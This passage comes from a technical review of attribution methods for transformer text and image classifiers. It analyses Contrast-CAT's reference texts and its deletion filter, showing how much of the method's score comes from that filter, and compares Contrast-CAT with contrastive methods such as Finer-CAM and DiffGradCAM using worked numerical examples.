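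CA-LIG deals with the problem Contrast-CAT leaves open by applying Integrated Gradients in every layer, which handles nonlinear steps better than a single gradient. It then combines the results with the gradients of the attention weights. However, it uses a zero baseline, which Contrast-CAT was designed to avoid. The two methods could be combined by starting the integration path from a reference activation, but this would be slow. Mersha and Kalita use 50 steps per path, so with 12 layers and 30 references, the combination would need 18,000 gradient computations per text, compared with one for Contrast-CAT's formula.

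The text experiments for CA-LIG provide little evidence about faithfulness, because they measure how much the explanations overlap with words that people marked as reasons. The image experiments did use deletion, and the area under the probability curve was 0.215 for CA-LIG and 0.237 for the best older method (lower is better).

Roy, Roy and Roy (2026), in *How Faithful Are Post-hoc Explanations for Transformer-Based Software Models?*, apply a related idea to models that process program code. Their method, CoScoreX, scores tokens by combining information from similar inputs with information from the opposite class. They tested it against six other methods on four Transformers and describe its faithfulness as "competitive and stable". This result is far more modest than Han and colleagues', but it is only weak evidence about Contrast-CAT because CoScoreX uses a different formula and was tested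 on different tasks.

*CREG* (2026), which studies how models that combine images and text handle spatial relations, also multiplies gradients by activations in several layers, but it puts the contrast in the score it explains and uses no reference activations. *Learning to Explain* (2026) trains a network to predict token importance from attention patterns and compares it with thirteen methods, including AttCAT and a random baseline, a control missing from Han and colleagues' main comparison.

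### Plots of the activations

Han and colleagues also offer visual evidence that the subtraction removes class-irrelevant features. For five layers of BERT and each of the four review datasets, they averaged every text's activations over its tokens. They reduced these averages to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points vary most, and coloured the points by class. Positive and negative reviews overlap before the subtraction but form much more distinct groups afterwards in all five layers.

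A short calculation shows why this would happen anyway. Write a text's activation as $s + \mu_c + \varepsilon$, where $s$ is the part that all texts share, $\mu_c$ is the part typical of class $c$, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever is particular to the text. The references for a positive review are negative reviews, and the other way round. If the plots subtract the average of many references, this average is close to the mean of the opposite class:

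$$\text{positive: } (s + \mu_+ + \varepsilon) - (s + \mu_-) = (\mu_+ - \mu_-) + \varepsilon$$

$$\text{negative: } (s + \mu_- + \varepsilon) - (s + \mu_+) = -(\mu_+ - \mu_-) + \varepsilon$$

The subtraction doubles the distance between the class means, from $\mu_+ - \mu_-$ to $2(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, without changing the spread within each class, which comes from $\varepsilon$.

Suppose that, in one dimension, positive reviews average 11 and negative reviews 9, both with a standard deviation of 2. If the two groups are bell-shaped and equal in size, the best dividing line misclassifies 31% of the reviews. After the subtraction, the averages are 2 and −2, and the best line misclassifies only 16%. If the shared part is 10, removing it first would leave averages of 1 and −1, and the subtraction would again give 2 and −2, so the improvement doesn't depend on there being a shared part to remove.

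The plots could not have shown the removal of $s$, because subtracting the same vector from every text moves all the points together, and principal component analysis centres the points first. The plots change because positive and negative reviews have different vectors subtracted from them. The clearer groups therefore do not help classify a new review, since choosing its references requires knowing its class.

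The subtraction can even create groups where the activations contain no information about the class. Suppose that both classes have the same true mean, and that the 768 entries vary independently with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The averages of two sets of 30 references will still differ slightly in every entry, and over all entries the distance between them is about

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 768}{30}} \approx 7.2\,\sigma$$

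Subtracting one average from the positive reviews and the other from the negative reviews pushes the two groups apart by this distance. The spread in that direction is only $\sigma$, so the plot would show two cleanly separated clouds. Real activations vary mostly in far fewer directions, so the effect would be smaller in BERT, but it could account for some of the separation in the plots.

The unchanged $\varepsilon$ is also a problem for the claim, because reviews within each class differ in length, style and subject, and subtracting a fixed average leaves these differences as they were. The reference average may even add some. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), a paper on changing a model's behaviour by adding vectors to its activations, warns that a simple difference between class means can carry irrelevant variation in topic, style or length. It instead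 compares the target class with the average of all class means, then projects the difference onto directions in which the target class varies but the other classes vary little. Contrast-CAT has no such projection, so it depends on its choice of references to keep irrelevant differences out.

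## Choosing, averaging and filtering the references

Han and colleagues' Contrast-CAT stores 30 references per class, all training texts to which the model gives that class a probability below 0.001. On BERT, subtracting these references improves only slightly on AttCAT. Most of the improvement appears only after a deletion test discards the weaker maps, and that test is nearly the same as the one later used to score the result.

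### The reference library

To explain a positive verdict on an SST2 review, Contrast-CAT subtracts texts such as "Excruciatingly unfunny and pitifully unromantic" and "Contains very few laughs and even less surprises". For a negative verdict, it uses texts such as "Very well written and very well acted" and "A wild, endearing, masterful documentary". Like the explained text, these references are film reviews, but they express strongly opposite sentiment. With two classes, a probability below 0.001 for one class means one above 0.999 for the other, which requires a gap of at least 6.9 between the logits.

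With more classes, the rule is less specific, because a news article with a very low probability for "sports" could be about business or science. One reason Han and colleagues give for using several references is that a text may share features with several other classes, and a reference from one class would remove only some of those features. The four review datasets have only one other class, so if several references help there, it must be for some other reason.

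The choice of eligible texts for the library hardly matters. On SST2, the library gives an AOPC of 0.654. When Han and colleagues instead drew 30 eligible texts at random for every explanation, the mean AOPC over 30 runs was 0.647 with a standard deviation of 0.009, so the library's advantage is within the normal variation.

With the library, an explanation takes 2.1 seconds per SST2 review, compared with 4.8 seconds with fresh draws and 22.7 seconds for TIS. But the library takes up memory. A reference of 512 tokens has 12 × 512 × 768 activations in BERT, about 19 megabytes at four bytes per number, so 30 such references for each of two classes take up 1.1 gigabytes. Han and colleagues call this the method's main limitation and hope to find substitutes that need less memory.

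### Averaging the maps and averaging the references

One cheaper substitute follows from the formula. The gradients and attention weights come from the explained text alone, so the reference enters only through a term that is linear in it. For $m$ references $R_1, \dots, R_m$ with average $\bar R$,

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m} I_{R_r}(x)_i = \mathrm{AttCAT}_i - \sum_{l=1}^{L}\bar\alpha_i^l\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial A_{i,j}^l}\,\bar R_{i,j}^l = I_{\bar R}(x)_i$$

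Averaging 30 maps therefore gives the same result as subtracting one average reference. Without the filter, the library could store a single average per class and use a thirtieth of the memory. Contrast-CAT would then be AttCAT with one fixed baseline for each predicted class.

Averaging helps with a misplaced shared feature just as it does with a misplaced word such as "Great". In the two-feature example, the gradients are 0.3 for the shared feature and 0.5 for negative sentiment, and the activations are (5, 0) for "It" and (1, 2) for "slow". Suppose a second reference happens to have little of the shared feature under "It" and a lot of it under "slow":

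| Reference | Under "It" | Under "slow" | Score of "It" | Score of "slow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well matched | (5, −0.2) | (1, −2) | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Badly matched | (1, 0) | (4, −2) | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Average of the two | (3, −0.1) | (2.5, −2) | 0.65 | 1.55 |

The second reference alone would rank "It" first, because the subtraction leaves 4 units of the shared feature at "It" and −3 at "slow". Averaging the references puts "slow" clearly ahead again.

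This works only if the method averages the raw scores. Libra-CAM rescales each map to a range from 0 to 1 before averaging. With two tokens, the well-matched map, which prefers "slow" by 1.9, would become (0, 1), and the badly matched map, which prefers "It" by only 0.1, would become (1, 0). Their average would be a tie because rescaling gives both preferences the same weight. Contrast-CAT's formula contains no rescaling, but the heatmaps that Han and colleagues print run up to 1, so some rescaling takes place. The identity holds for their results only if the rescaling comes after the averaging, which could be checked in their released code.

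At any one position, 30 reviews mostly have different words. Their average keeps what reviews of the opposite class have in common at that position and blurs the rest, so the score for "slow" no longer depends on whether it is compared with "whole" or "full". But the average can't cancel a feature that only a few words share.

### Texts of different lengths

Matching tokens by position assumes that each position exists in both texts. "It is very slow." has seven tokens, including the two special ones, while the reference "It is a whole lot of fun" has at least nine and no full stop. The review's full stop is therefore matched with "lot", and its separator token with "of". Timkey and van Schijndel found that the largest entries in BERT's activations respond especially to full stops, so such a mismatch can leave a large remainder.

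A reference that is shorter than the explained text is a bigger problem. An implementation could fill the missing positions with padding tokens, but the vectors BERT computes for them are meaningless. It could also subtract zero there, which would give the later tokens plain AttCAT scores. In the two-feature example, a filler word with the activation (5, 0) scores 0.1 if it is compared with (5, −0.2) in the reference and 1.5 if the reference has already ended. The same word could therefore rank low early in a review and high near its end.

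The library could avoid this by storing only long references, but that would take more memory and leave fewer eligible texts. In practice, the problem can't ruin the results, because IMDB reviews often run to hundreds of words and Contrast-CAT gets its highest AOPC on BERT with that dataset. Anyone who wants to reproduce the numbers still needs the rule, and would have to find it in the code.

### Opposite, random and same-class references

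To test whether the choice of class matters, Han and colleagues replaced the references with randomly selected training texts, and then with texts from the same class as the explained one. The table gives AOPC in the MoRF order and adds AttCAT, which subtracts nothing:

| References | Amazon | Yelp | SST2 | IMDB | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite class (Contrast-CAT) | 0.703 | 0.687 | 0.654 | 0.738 | 0.696 |
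| Random | 0.513 | 0.496 | 0.433 | 0.634 | 0.519 |
| Same class | 0.144 | 0.159 | 0.089 | 0.124 | 0.129 |
| None (AttCAT) | 0.527 | 0.470 | 0.461 | 0.644 | 0.526 |

This is the most direct evidence that the class of the reference matters. On SST2, the same-class score of 0.089 is lower than that of any of the twelve methods in the main comparison, which suggests that these maps rank the important words near the bottom. The two-feature example shows how this can happen. If the reference is even more negative than the review, with (5, 0.2) under "It" and (1, 3) under "slow", then "It" scores −0.1 and "slow", the most negative word, comes last at −0.5.

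Han and colleagues conclude from the comparison that contrasting effectively reduces non-target signals, their term for class-irrelevant features. The results with random references suggest a different explanation. In a balanced two-class dataset, about half of the random references belong to each class, so their average contains whatever all reviews share and roughly equal amounts of positive and negative sentiment. Subtracting it should remove the shared part and leave the sentiment intact. If shared features spoiled AttCAT's maps, random references should improve them, but the mean AOPC is 0.519 with random references and 0.526 with none. Subtracting opposite-class references removes the same shared part and also adds the opposite of the references' sentiment to the difference. Any advantage they have over random references must come from that addition.

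This argument assumes that each random map averages many references. Han and colleagues report means over 30 repetitions but don't give the number of references in each. If each repetition used only one, poor matching would have lowered the score. They also ran the comparison only on BERT. Removing a shared component might help much more on GPT-2, where CAT ranks the words of IMDB reviews almost exactly backwards.

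The effect of the limit on the class probability fits the same explanation. The average AOPC over the four review datasets rises from 0.627 with a limit of 0.1 to 0.651 with 0.01 and 0.696 with 0.001. In a two-class model, these limits correspond to gaps of at least 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9 between a reference's logits, so a stricter limit selects more extreme examples of the opposite class, but not necessarily texts that share more with the explained one.

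The LOdds values for the three limits, 0.450, 0.448 and 0.127, are odd. In the main results, a strong method's AOPC and LOdds add up to between 0.82 and 0.85 on average. The same is true here with the strictest limit, but with the other two they add up to about 1.1. The AOPC values look more trustworthy because they rise steadily.

### The deletion filter

Han and colleagues do not expect every reference to give a reliable map, so they test each map on the explained text before averaging. They delete its top tokens one by one, record how far the probability $p$ of the target class has fallen after each deletion, and average the falls:

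$$S(I_R) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(p - \tilde p^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $\tilde p^{(k)}$ is the probability without the top $k$ tokens, and $K$ is the number of deletions. The filter keeps the maps that score at least one standard deviation above the mean. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, about 16% of the maps pass, or about five out of 30. Han and colleagues do list five reference texts for "It is very slow."

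If a few maps are much worse than the others, the filter may reject every map. With 29 maps at 0.6 and one at 0.3, the mean is 0.59 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so no map reaches the threshold of 0.64. Libra-CAM keeps all maps in this case. The description of Contrast-CAT has no rule for it, and the Contrast-CAT formula would divide by zero.

MoRF AOPC averages the same kind of fall, but only over deletions of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the tokens, which for a 20-token review means $k$ = 2, 4, 6, ..., 18. If the filter deletes up to 18 tokens, it has already run all of these deletions for every map. The filter is a legitimate part of the method because it doesn't need the correct label or any other hidden information. But it lets Contrast-CAT try 30 maps on the evaluation's own test and keep the best few, while AttCAT has only one map and no such selection.

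Selecting maps this way can raise the score a great deal. Suppose the scores of the 30 maps for a text follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The maps that score above 0.65 then have a mean score of about 0.70. Averaging those maps produces a new map with its own score, which will probably be close to theirs.

### How much the filter adds

Han and colleagues also measured what each component contributes, using BERT and the mean MoRF AOPC over the four review datasets. They do not report figures for maps without a reference, but these can be worked out from their main results, because without a reference the formula reduces to CAT or AttCAT.

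| | Without attention weights | With attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 0.502 (CAT) | 0.526 (AttCAT) |
| One reference | 0.456 | not reported |
| Many references, averaged | 0.506 | 0.556 |
| Many references, filtered | not reported | 0.696 |

Subtracting a single reference makes the maps worse than subtracting nothing. Averaging over many references fixes this but improves on CAT by only 0.004. With attention weights, the references improve on AttCAT by 0.030 and on TIS, which averages 0.534, by 0.022. Adding the filter gains another 0.140, which is more than four fifths of Contrast-CAT's lead over AttCAT.

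This division gives the filter slightly too much credit, because the filter depends on the references for different maps to choose from. Han and colleagues found that AOPC rises sharply as the number of references increases from zero to five, then levels off between 25 and 30. More references make the average more precise but also give the filter more candidates, and the curve doesn't separate these two effects.

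The filter also complicates the random control. If Han and colleagues had applied it to the random references, about 15 of the 30 candidates would have used texts of the opposite class, and the filter would mostly have kept those. The result should have been close to that of Contrast-CAT, but it was 0.519, lower than the 0.556 that opposite-class references reach without the filter. They probably left the filter out, in which case the proper comparison is 0.556 against 0.519, and the benefit of choosing the opposite class shrinks from 0.177 to 0.037.

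The method keeps a small lead even with little selection. Han and colleagues tried a lenient filter that keeps every map scoring above the mean minus one standard deviation, which discards only about five of 30. With this filter, the method still beats AttCAT on all four datasets and TIS on three, losing narrowly to TIS on Amazon (0.557 against 0.560). The result still depends strongly on selection, as the mean AOPC rises from 0.58 with this filter to 0.64 when the threshold is the mean and 0.70 with the standard filter.

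The filter affects the LeRF results less directly. Contrast-CAT's mean LeRF score on BERT is 0.075, compared with 0.107 for TransAtt and 0.116 for AttCAT (lower is better). The filter can still contribute to this improvement, because a map it keeps for ranking "slow" first also places "slow" last in the LeRF order. Han and colleagues measured the effect of removing each component only in the MoRF order, so their results can't show how much of the LeRF improvement comes from the references.

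### Searching for the best score directly

If maps are judged by how far the probability falls, a method could skip the activations and search for the ranking that causes the largest fall. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) does this for a RoBERTa model on film reviews. The search tries every word in first place, keeps the best partial rankings, and repeats this for each later place with the remaining words. It looks for rankings whose top words damage the prediction when deleted and preserve it when kept. Its rankings gave an average fall of 0.740 after deletion, compared with 0.682 for LIME, the best of five ordinary methods, and 0.218 for a random ranking.

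Even the simplest version, which keeps only one partial ranking at each step, reached 0.717 and needs about 380 model runs for a review of 19 words. Contrast-CAT's filter needs up to 570 runs for the same review, 19 deletions for each of 30 maps. Judged by this test alone, the activations, gradients and references seem unnecessary.

A ranking optimised for one test could do badly on others. Zhou and Shah checked for this and found little sign of it. Deleting words according to their rankings changed the predicted class after an average of 25.2% of the words, compared with 28.1% for LIME. Their rankings also did about as well as the others when Zhou and Shah added noise to the order of the words.

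In a stronger check, Zhou and Shah used models whose evidence was known. They gave reviews random labels and inserted words such as "terrible" or "excellent" to match, so a model could be accurate only by relying on the inserted words. The search and LIME both found all of them. When whole sentences were inserted into the reviews of one class only, the search recovered 92% of the inserted words and LIME 84%. When the evidence was a choice between small words, such as "a" for one label and "the" for the other, the search recovered only 60%, compared with 65% for SHAP, which averages each word's effect over many partial texts. Zhou and Shah say this is because deleting words does not turn a text into one of the other class. This matters for Contrast-CAT because its references are meant to represent the other class, but its filter judges them by deletion.

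So optimising for a deletion test can produce good explanations, and the filter may well improve Contrast-CAT's maps. Image researchers now optimise for such tests openly. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to draw maps that score well both when the top-ranked pixels are removed from the image and when they are added to a blank one. Both scores depend on sorting the pixels, which has no useful gradient, so the paper replaces the sorting with a smooth approximation. During training it also ranks regions of varying size instead of single pixels, partly to prevent the network from exploiting artefacts of the test. But a method that optimises for the test should be compared with others that do, and none of the eleven methods compared with Contrast-CAT on BERT has its filter.

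### A fair comparison

Based on the published numbers, a filter could bring a rival method close to Contrast-CAT's score. The baseline that multiplies attention weights by their gradients has a mean MoRF AOPC of 0.071 on the four review datasets, and its reversed ranking would score 0.689. If a filter used the same deletions as the test and kept the better of the map and its reverse for each text, the baseline would reach at least 0.689, compared with 0.696 for Contrast-CAT with 30 candidates.

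A fair test would give every method the same number of candidate maps, the same filter and the same number of model runs. AttCAT could produce 30 candidates by summing over different random subsets of layers. Random references would be a poor source of candidates, because the filter would favour the half that belongs to the opposite class and so reintroduce Contrast-CAT's own references. The references would add little beyond variety among the candidates if filtered AttCAT came close to 0.70, but would contribute something that selection alone can't provide if it stayed well below that.

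The final score should also come from a different test than the one the filter uses, such as one that replaces words with mask tokens instead of deleting them. A simpler check would be to report Contrast-CAT's LeRF score without its filter and compare it with AttCAT's 0.116.

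## Contrasting the class scores instead of the activations

Contrast-CAT subtracts the activations of reference texts, whose words rarely line up with those of the explained text. Other methods need no references because they leave the activations unchanged and explain the difference between two class scores instead of a single score. A feature that raises both scores equally has zero gradient in this difference, so it drops out of the explanation wherever it occurs in the input. How much this changes the map depends on how many other classes there are and which of their scores the method subtracts. With only two classes, as in film reviews, the map barely changes.

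### Finer-CAM

The blue grosbeak and the grandala are both blue birds that differ mainly in their wings. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, found that a classifier's weights for such species are similar, so Grad-CAM draws nearly the same map for both. Their method replaces the gradient of the target logit $y^c$ with the gradient of a difference. For a similar class $d$, the weight of channel $k$ becomes

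$$\alpha_k^{c,d} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial\,(y^c - \gamma\, y^d)}{\partial A_{ij}^k} = \alpha_k^c - \gamma\,\alpha_k^d$$

where $\gamma$ is normally 0.6. Finer-CAM computes these weights for three similar classes and averages them. It then continues like Grad-CAM.

With invented weights for a body channel and a wing channel, the contrast works like this:

| Channel | Weight for "grosbeak" | Weight for "grandala" | Weight after the contrast |
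|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.32 |
| Wing | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.44 |

If each channel has an activation of 1 at its own part of the bird, Grad-CAM's map peaks at the body and Finer-CAM's at the wing. But a $\gamma$ of 0.6 leaves 40% of every shared feature in place, so with an activation of 2, the body would score 0.64, still more than the wing. Only $\gamma = 1$ removes the body completely, with a score of 0 for the body and 0.4 for the wing. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, their own measure of class contrast peaked at 0.8, but they chose 0.6 after also considering the plain fall in confidence.

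Subtracting one finished Grad-CAM map from another would not give the same result, because each map has already passed through the ReLU. If the weighted sum at some position is −1 for the target and −3 for the rival, the position favours the target by 2, but both maps are 0 there, and so is their difference. Rescaling each map to the range 0 to 1 causes a similar problem. If the body is the peak of both maps, with values of 4 and 2, it becomes 1 in both and cancels. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, direct subtraction produced noisy maps.

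Without these two steps, the order does not matter. *Divisive Decisions* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) subtracts the raw maps of two classes, such as real and synthetic faces, and rescales only afterwards. This gives exactly the map of the logit difference, with $\gamma = 1$.

### Relative confidence drop

Zhang and colleagues argue that masking the right pixels should hurt the target class but not a similar one. They therefore measure the relative confidence drop. Let $p^c$ and $p^d$ be the probabilities of the target and of the most similar class, and let $\tilde p^c$ and $\tilde p^d$ be the probabilities after masking a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels:

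$$\mathrm{RD} = (p^c - \tilde p^c) - (p^d - \tilde p^d)$$

If the target class's score falls from 0.80 to 0.50 while the similar class's score rises from 0.10 to 0.25, the relative drop is 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45. If the similar class's score falls to 0.05 instead, the relative drop is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. In a two-class problem, the other class's score rises by as much as the target's falls, so the relative drop is twice the drop in the target's score.

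The main tests used CLIP, a Vision Transformer trained on images with captions, and added a linear classifier on top. Birds-525 and CUB-200 are collections of bird photographs, with 525 and 200 species. These are the results with Grad-CAM as the starting point:

| Measure | Dataset | Grad-CAM | Finer-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative drop, top 5% masked (higher is better) | Birds-525 | 0.174 | 0.192 |
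| | CUB-200 | 0.101 | 0.112 |
| Localization (higher is better) | CUB-200 | 0.582 | 0.629 |
| | Cars | 0.561 | 0.565 |
| Plain deletion (lower is better) | Birds-525 | 0.079 | 0.076 |
| | CUB-200 | 0.024 | 0.024 |

*Finer-CAM* and its supplement cover five datasets, three base methods and two image encoders. The relative drop at 5% improves in 29 of the 30 combinations. The exception is Score-CAM on Birds-525 with the DINOv2 encoder, where the relative drop falls from 0.042 to 0.036.

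However, the measure rewards what the method computes. When Zhang and colleagues contrasted the target only with the model's second prediction, the relative drop on Birds-525 reached 0.198, and they acknowledge that this choice directly optimizes the measure. With the third prediction it was 0.178, and with the fourth it was 0.174, the same as for plain Grad-CAM. The gain shows that the contrast works as intended, but not that the map is more faithful in general.

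Localization is a more independent check because it does not involve a rival class. It measures how much of a map's weight falls inside a box around the object, and it improved in all 18 combinations that had boxes. But the box encloses the whole bird, so the improvement shows that less of the weight falls on the background, without showing whether more of it falls on the wing.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the flat deletion results to the fact that the test doesn't account for similar classes. This is only partly right, since the target's softmax probability already falls when another class's logit rises. They argue more convincingly that a full deletion curve gives little information about small details. Once the wing is deleted, most of the curve depends on the order of the remaining pixels.

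### Logits and probabilities

The softmax makes a contrast between classes even if nobody asks for one. Differentiating the probability $p_c$ with respect to the logits gives

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial y^c} = p_c(1 - p_c), \qquad \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial y^k} = -\,p_c\,p_k \quad (k \neq c)$$

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to any activation is

$$\nabla p_c = p_c(1-p_c)\Big(\nabla y^c - \sum_{k\neq c}\frac{p_k}{1-p_c}\,\nabla y^k\Big)$$

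This is another form of the identity that Cai proved for whole maps. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.6, "dog" 0.3 and "fox" 0.1. The gradient of the "cat" probability is then 0.24 times the gradient of $y^{\text{cat}} - 0.75\,y^{\text{dog}} - 0.25\,y^{\text{fox}}$. Rescaling the map removes the factor of 0.24, leaving a contrast that weights each rival in proportion to its probability. So a gradient method contrasts classes if it explains the probability, as Libra-CAM does, but not if it explains the logit, as Grad-CAM and AttCAT do.

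Wang and Wang proposed this weighted contrast as an explanation method in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022). Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge repeated the experiments with their own code in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025). In one experiment with nine networks, they changed the pixels of ImageNet photographs very slightly in the direction of a gradient. Following the ordinary gradient raised the target's logit, while following the weighted contrast raised its probability and the network's accuracy. The ordinary gradient therefore explains the logit, while the weighted contrast explains the probability, which, unlike the logit, tracks the network's decision.

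In another experiment, Eriksson and colleagues took bird photographs in which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. They kept only the regions that a map marked as evidence for a species, blurred the rest, and measured that species' share of the top two probabilities:

| Species explained | Intact photograph | Regions from Grad-CAM | Regions from the weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
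| Most likely | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Second most likely | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |

Keeping the contrastive regions for the second species reversed the average preference, unlike keeping Grad-CAM's regions. The test favours the contrastive method, because one species' share of the two species' combined probability depends only on the difference between their logits. But that difference is the right thing to measure for a reader who wants to know why the network chose one bird over the other.

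### Choosing the rivals

Contrasting class scores predates both of these methods. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, examined layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a class score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. They found that its maps hardly distinguished one class from another. Their contrastive version computes a second map for the opposite of the target class, subtracts it from the first, and sets negative results to zero. According to *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023), this removes the parts common to both maps, which had dominated the original map.

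*Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) describes the opposite as all other classes together, each with an equal negative share of the target's score. It argues that these negative shares can cancel relevance in the wrong place, and gives an example of a small network in which relevance ends up at the wrong input. With 1,000 classes, equal shares also give a species almost identical to the target the same weight as a lorry. The paper instead uses the softmax gradient, which gives the most weight to the closest competitors.

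The question of how to weight the rivals returns in DiffGradCAM. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, replace Grad-CAM's logit with the logit minus a summary of all the others. The summary is their mean, their maximum, or the logarithm of their summed exponentials, known as log-sum-exp. The log-sum-exp version explains

$$y^c - \log\sum_{k\neq c} e^{y^k} = \log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$$

apart from a constant. This is the log-odds of the target class, and its gradient is the bracket in the softmax identity. After rescaling, the log-sum-exp version is therefore the same as Grad-CAM applied to the probability, and the same as Wang and Wang's weighted contrast.

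For the network that gives "cat" 0.6, "dog" 0.3 and "fox" 0.1, the methods subtract these multiples of the rivals' gradients:

| Method | "Dog" | "Fox" | Share of a common feature that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finer-CAM, averaged over both | 0.30 | 0.30 | 40% |
| DiffGradCAM, mean | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
| DiffGradCAM, maximum | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| DiffGradCAM, log-sum-exp | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0% |

Subtracting the mean hardly changes the map, although in theory it removes common features completely. On four networks trained on ImageNet, the mean squared difference from Grad-CAM was below 0.001 for the mean version. On ResNet-50, the difference was 0.066 for log-sum-exp and 0.086 for the maximum.

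The way classifiers learn would explain this. The usual training loss is $-\log p_c$ for the correct class, and its gradients with respect to all the logits add up to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore raises the weights of some classes and lowers those of others by the same total. The sum over all classes stays where it started, which is near zero. If the logits sum to about zero, the mean of the others is $-y^c/(C-1)$ for $C$ classes, and subtracting it gives

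$$y^c + \frac{y^c}{C-1} = \frac{C}{C-1}\,y^c$$

With 1,000 classes, this multiplies the logit by only 1.001, and rescaling removes that factor. The average of the other classes has almost no features of its own to subtract.

Piland and colleagues count the similarity to Grad-CAM as an advantage, because their aim is to resist manipulation. They fine-tuned the four networks so that Grad-CAM's maps moved to the edges of the picture while the predictions stayed accurate. On ResNet-50, this changed Grad-CAM's maps by 0.232 on average and those of the mean version by only 0.057. On ConvNeXt, however, the mean version did slightly worse than Grad-CAM (0.115 against 0.111). Piland and colleagues explain the robustness by saying that inflating a single logit leaves the gaps between logits unchanged, but it changes every gap that involves this logit. The gaps stay the same only if all logits rise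 by the same amount, and a network can manipulate Grad-CAM's maps this way by adding the same edge pattern to every class score. The mean version is useful against tampering, but it doesn't make the map of an ordinary network more specific to its class.

### Text classifiers

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, applied the idea to the last vector $h$ that a text classifier computes. Each class has a row of weights, and the logits are the products of these rows with $h$. To explain why the model chose class $c$ over class $d$, they take the difference of the two rows and project $h$ onto it:

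$$u = w_c - w_d, \qquad C(h) = \frac{u\,u^\top}{u^\top u}\,h$$

Any component of $h$ at right angles to $u$ adds the same amount to both logits, so the projection can remove it without changing the gap between them. With the weights from the bird example, $u$ is (0.8, 0.5) − (0.8, 0.1) = (0, 0.4). The projection turns $h$ = (1, 1) into (0, 1), which removes the body and keeps the wing.

Jacovi and colleagues measure how much a word or concept matters for the choice by removing it and recording the change in $p_c/(p_c + p_d)$. This share depends only on the logit gap $u^\top h$, which the projection leaves unchanged, so the measure would be the same without the projection. The contrast comes entirely from comparing two classes.

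The results depend on the choice of rival class. One RoBERTa model decided whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. When all the content words of the second sentence also appear in the first, models tend to answer "follows". Removing the traces of this overlap lowered the share of "follows" by 0.433 against "neither", but by only 0.006 against "contradicts". Another RoBERTa model predicted people's professions from short biographies. Removing the traces of gender changed the choice of "paralegal" over "attorney" by 0.804, and the choice of "nurse" over "physician" by 0.084. In the data, 9% of the paralegals and 62% of the attorneys are men. An explanation of "paralegal" alone would not show which distinction relies on gender.

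These experiments do not compare token maps with and without the contrast. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, did so for RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, each in three sizes. On the SST2 film reviews, they used relevance propagation on RoBERTa and compared the top words of maps for one logit with those of maps for the logit difference. The agreement was 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With more classes, the rank correlation between the two kinds of map varied a great deal:

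| Dataset | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, 5 medical professions | 0.88–0.93 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.38–0.62 |
| Animal descriptions, 8 classes | 0.97–0.99 | 0.70–0.86 | 0.54–0.79 |

T5 outputs its answer as a word, so its label is scored against its whole vocabulary. Eberle and colleagues conclude that contrasts are particularly useful for models that generate text. The two kinds of map were more alike when the model's prediction was more certain, most clearly for RoBERTa.

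The agreement on film reviews fits the arithmetic of the mean rival. If the logits sum to about zero and there are only two, each is the negative of the other, and their difference is simply twice the target logit. In the two-feature example from the discussion of AttCAT, the gradients of "negative" were 0.3 for the feature that all reviews share and 0.5 for negative sentiment. "It" scored 1.5 and "slow" 1.3. The effect of the contrast depends on the gradients of "positive":

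| Gradients of "positive" | Gradients of the difference | Score of "It" | Score of "slow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and −0.5 | 0 and 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| −0.3 and −0.5 | 0.6 and 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

In the first row, the shared feature raises both logits, and the contrast removes it without any reference text. In the second row, the logits are equal and opposite, and "It" still ranks first. Subtracting another review's activations can remove a shared feature that favours one class in this way, but subtracting the other class's score cannot. Contrasting the scores therefore cannot replace Contrast-CAT's references on the four review datasets, which it used for most of its experiments.

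Eberle and colleagues also tested the common belief that contrastive explanations are closer to human ones. For 100 biographies, they asked people to mark the words that explain why someone is, for example, a nurse, and in a separate task why that person is a nurse rather than a physician. People marked eight words on average for the plain question and four for the contrastive one. Over all professions, the models' plain and contrastive maps agreed about equally well with either set of marks, with differences of at most 0.06. This result removes one argument for preferring the contrast in classifiers with few classes, although agreement with people doesn't establish faithfulness.

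### Why a language model chose one word over another

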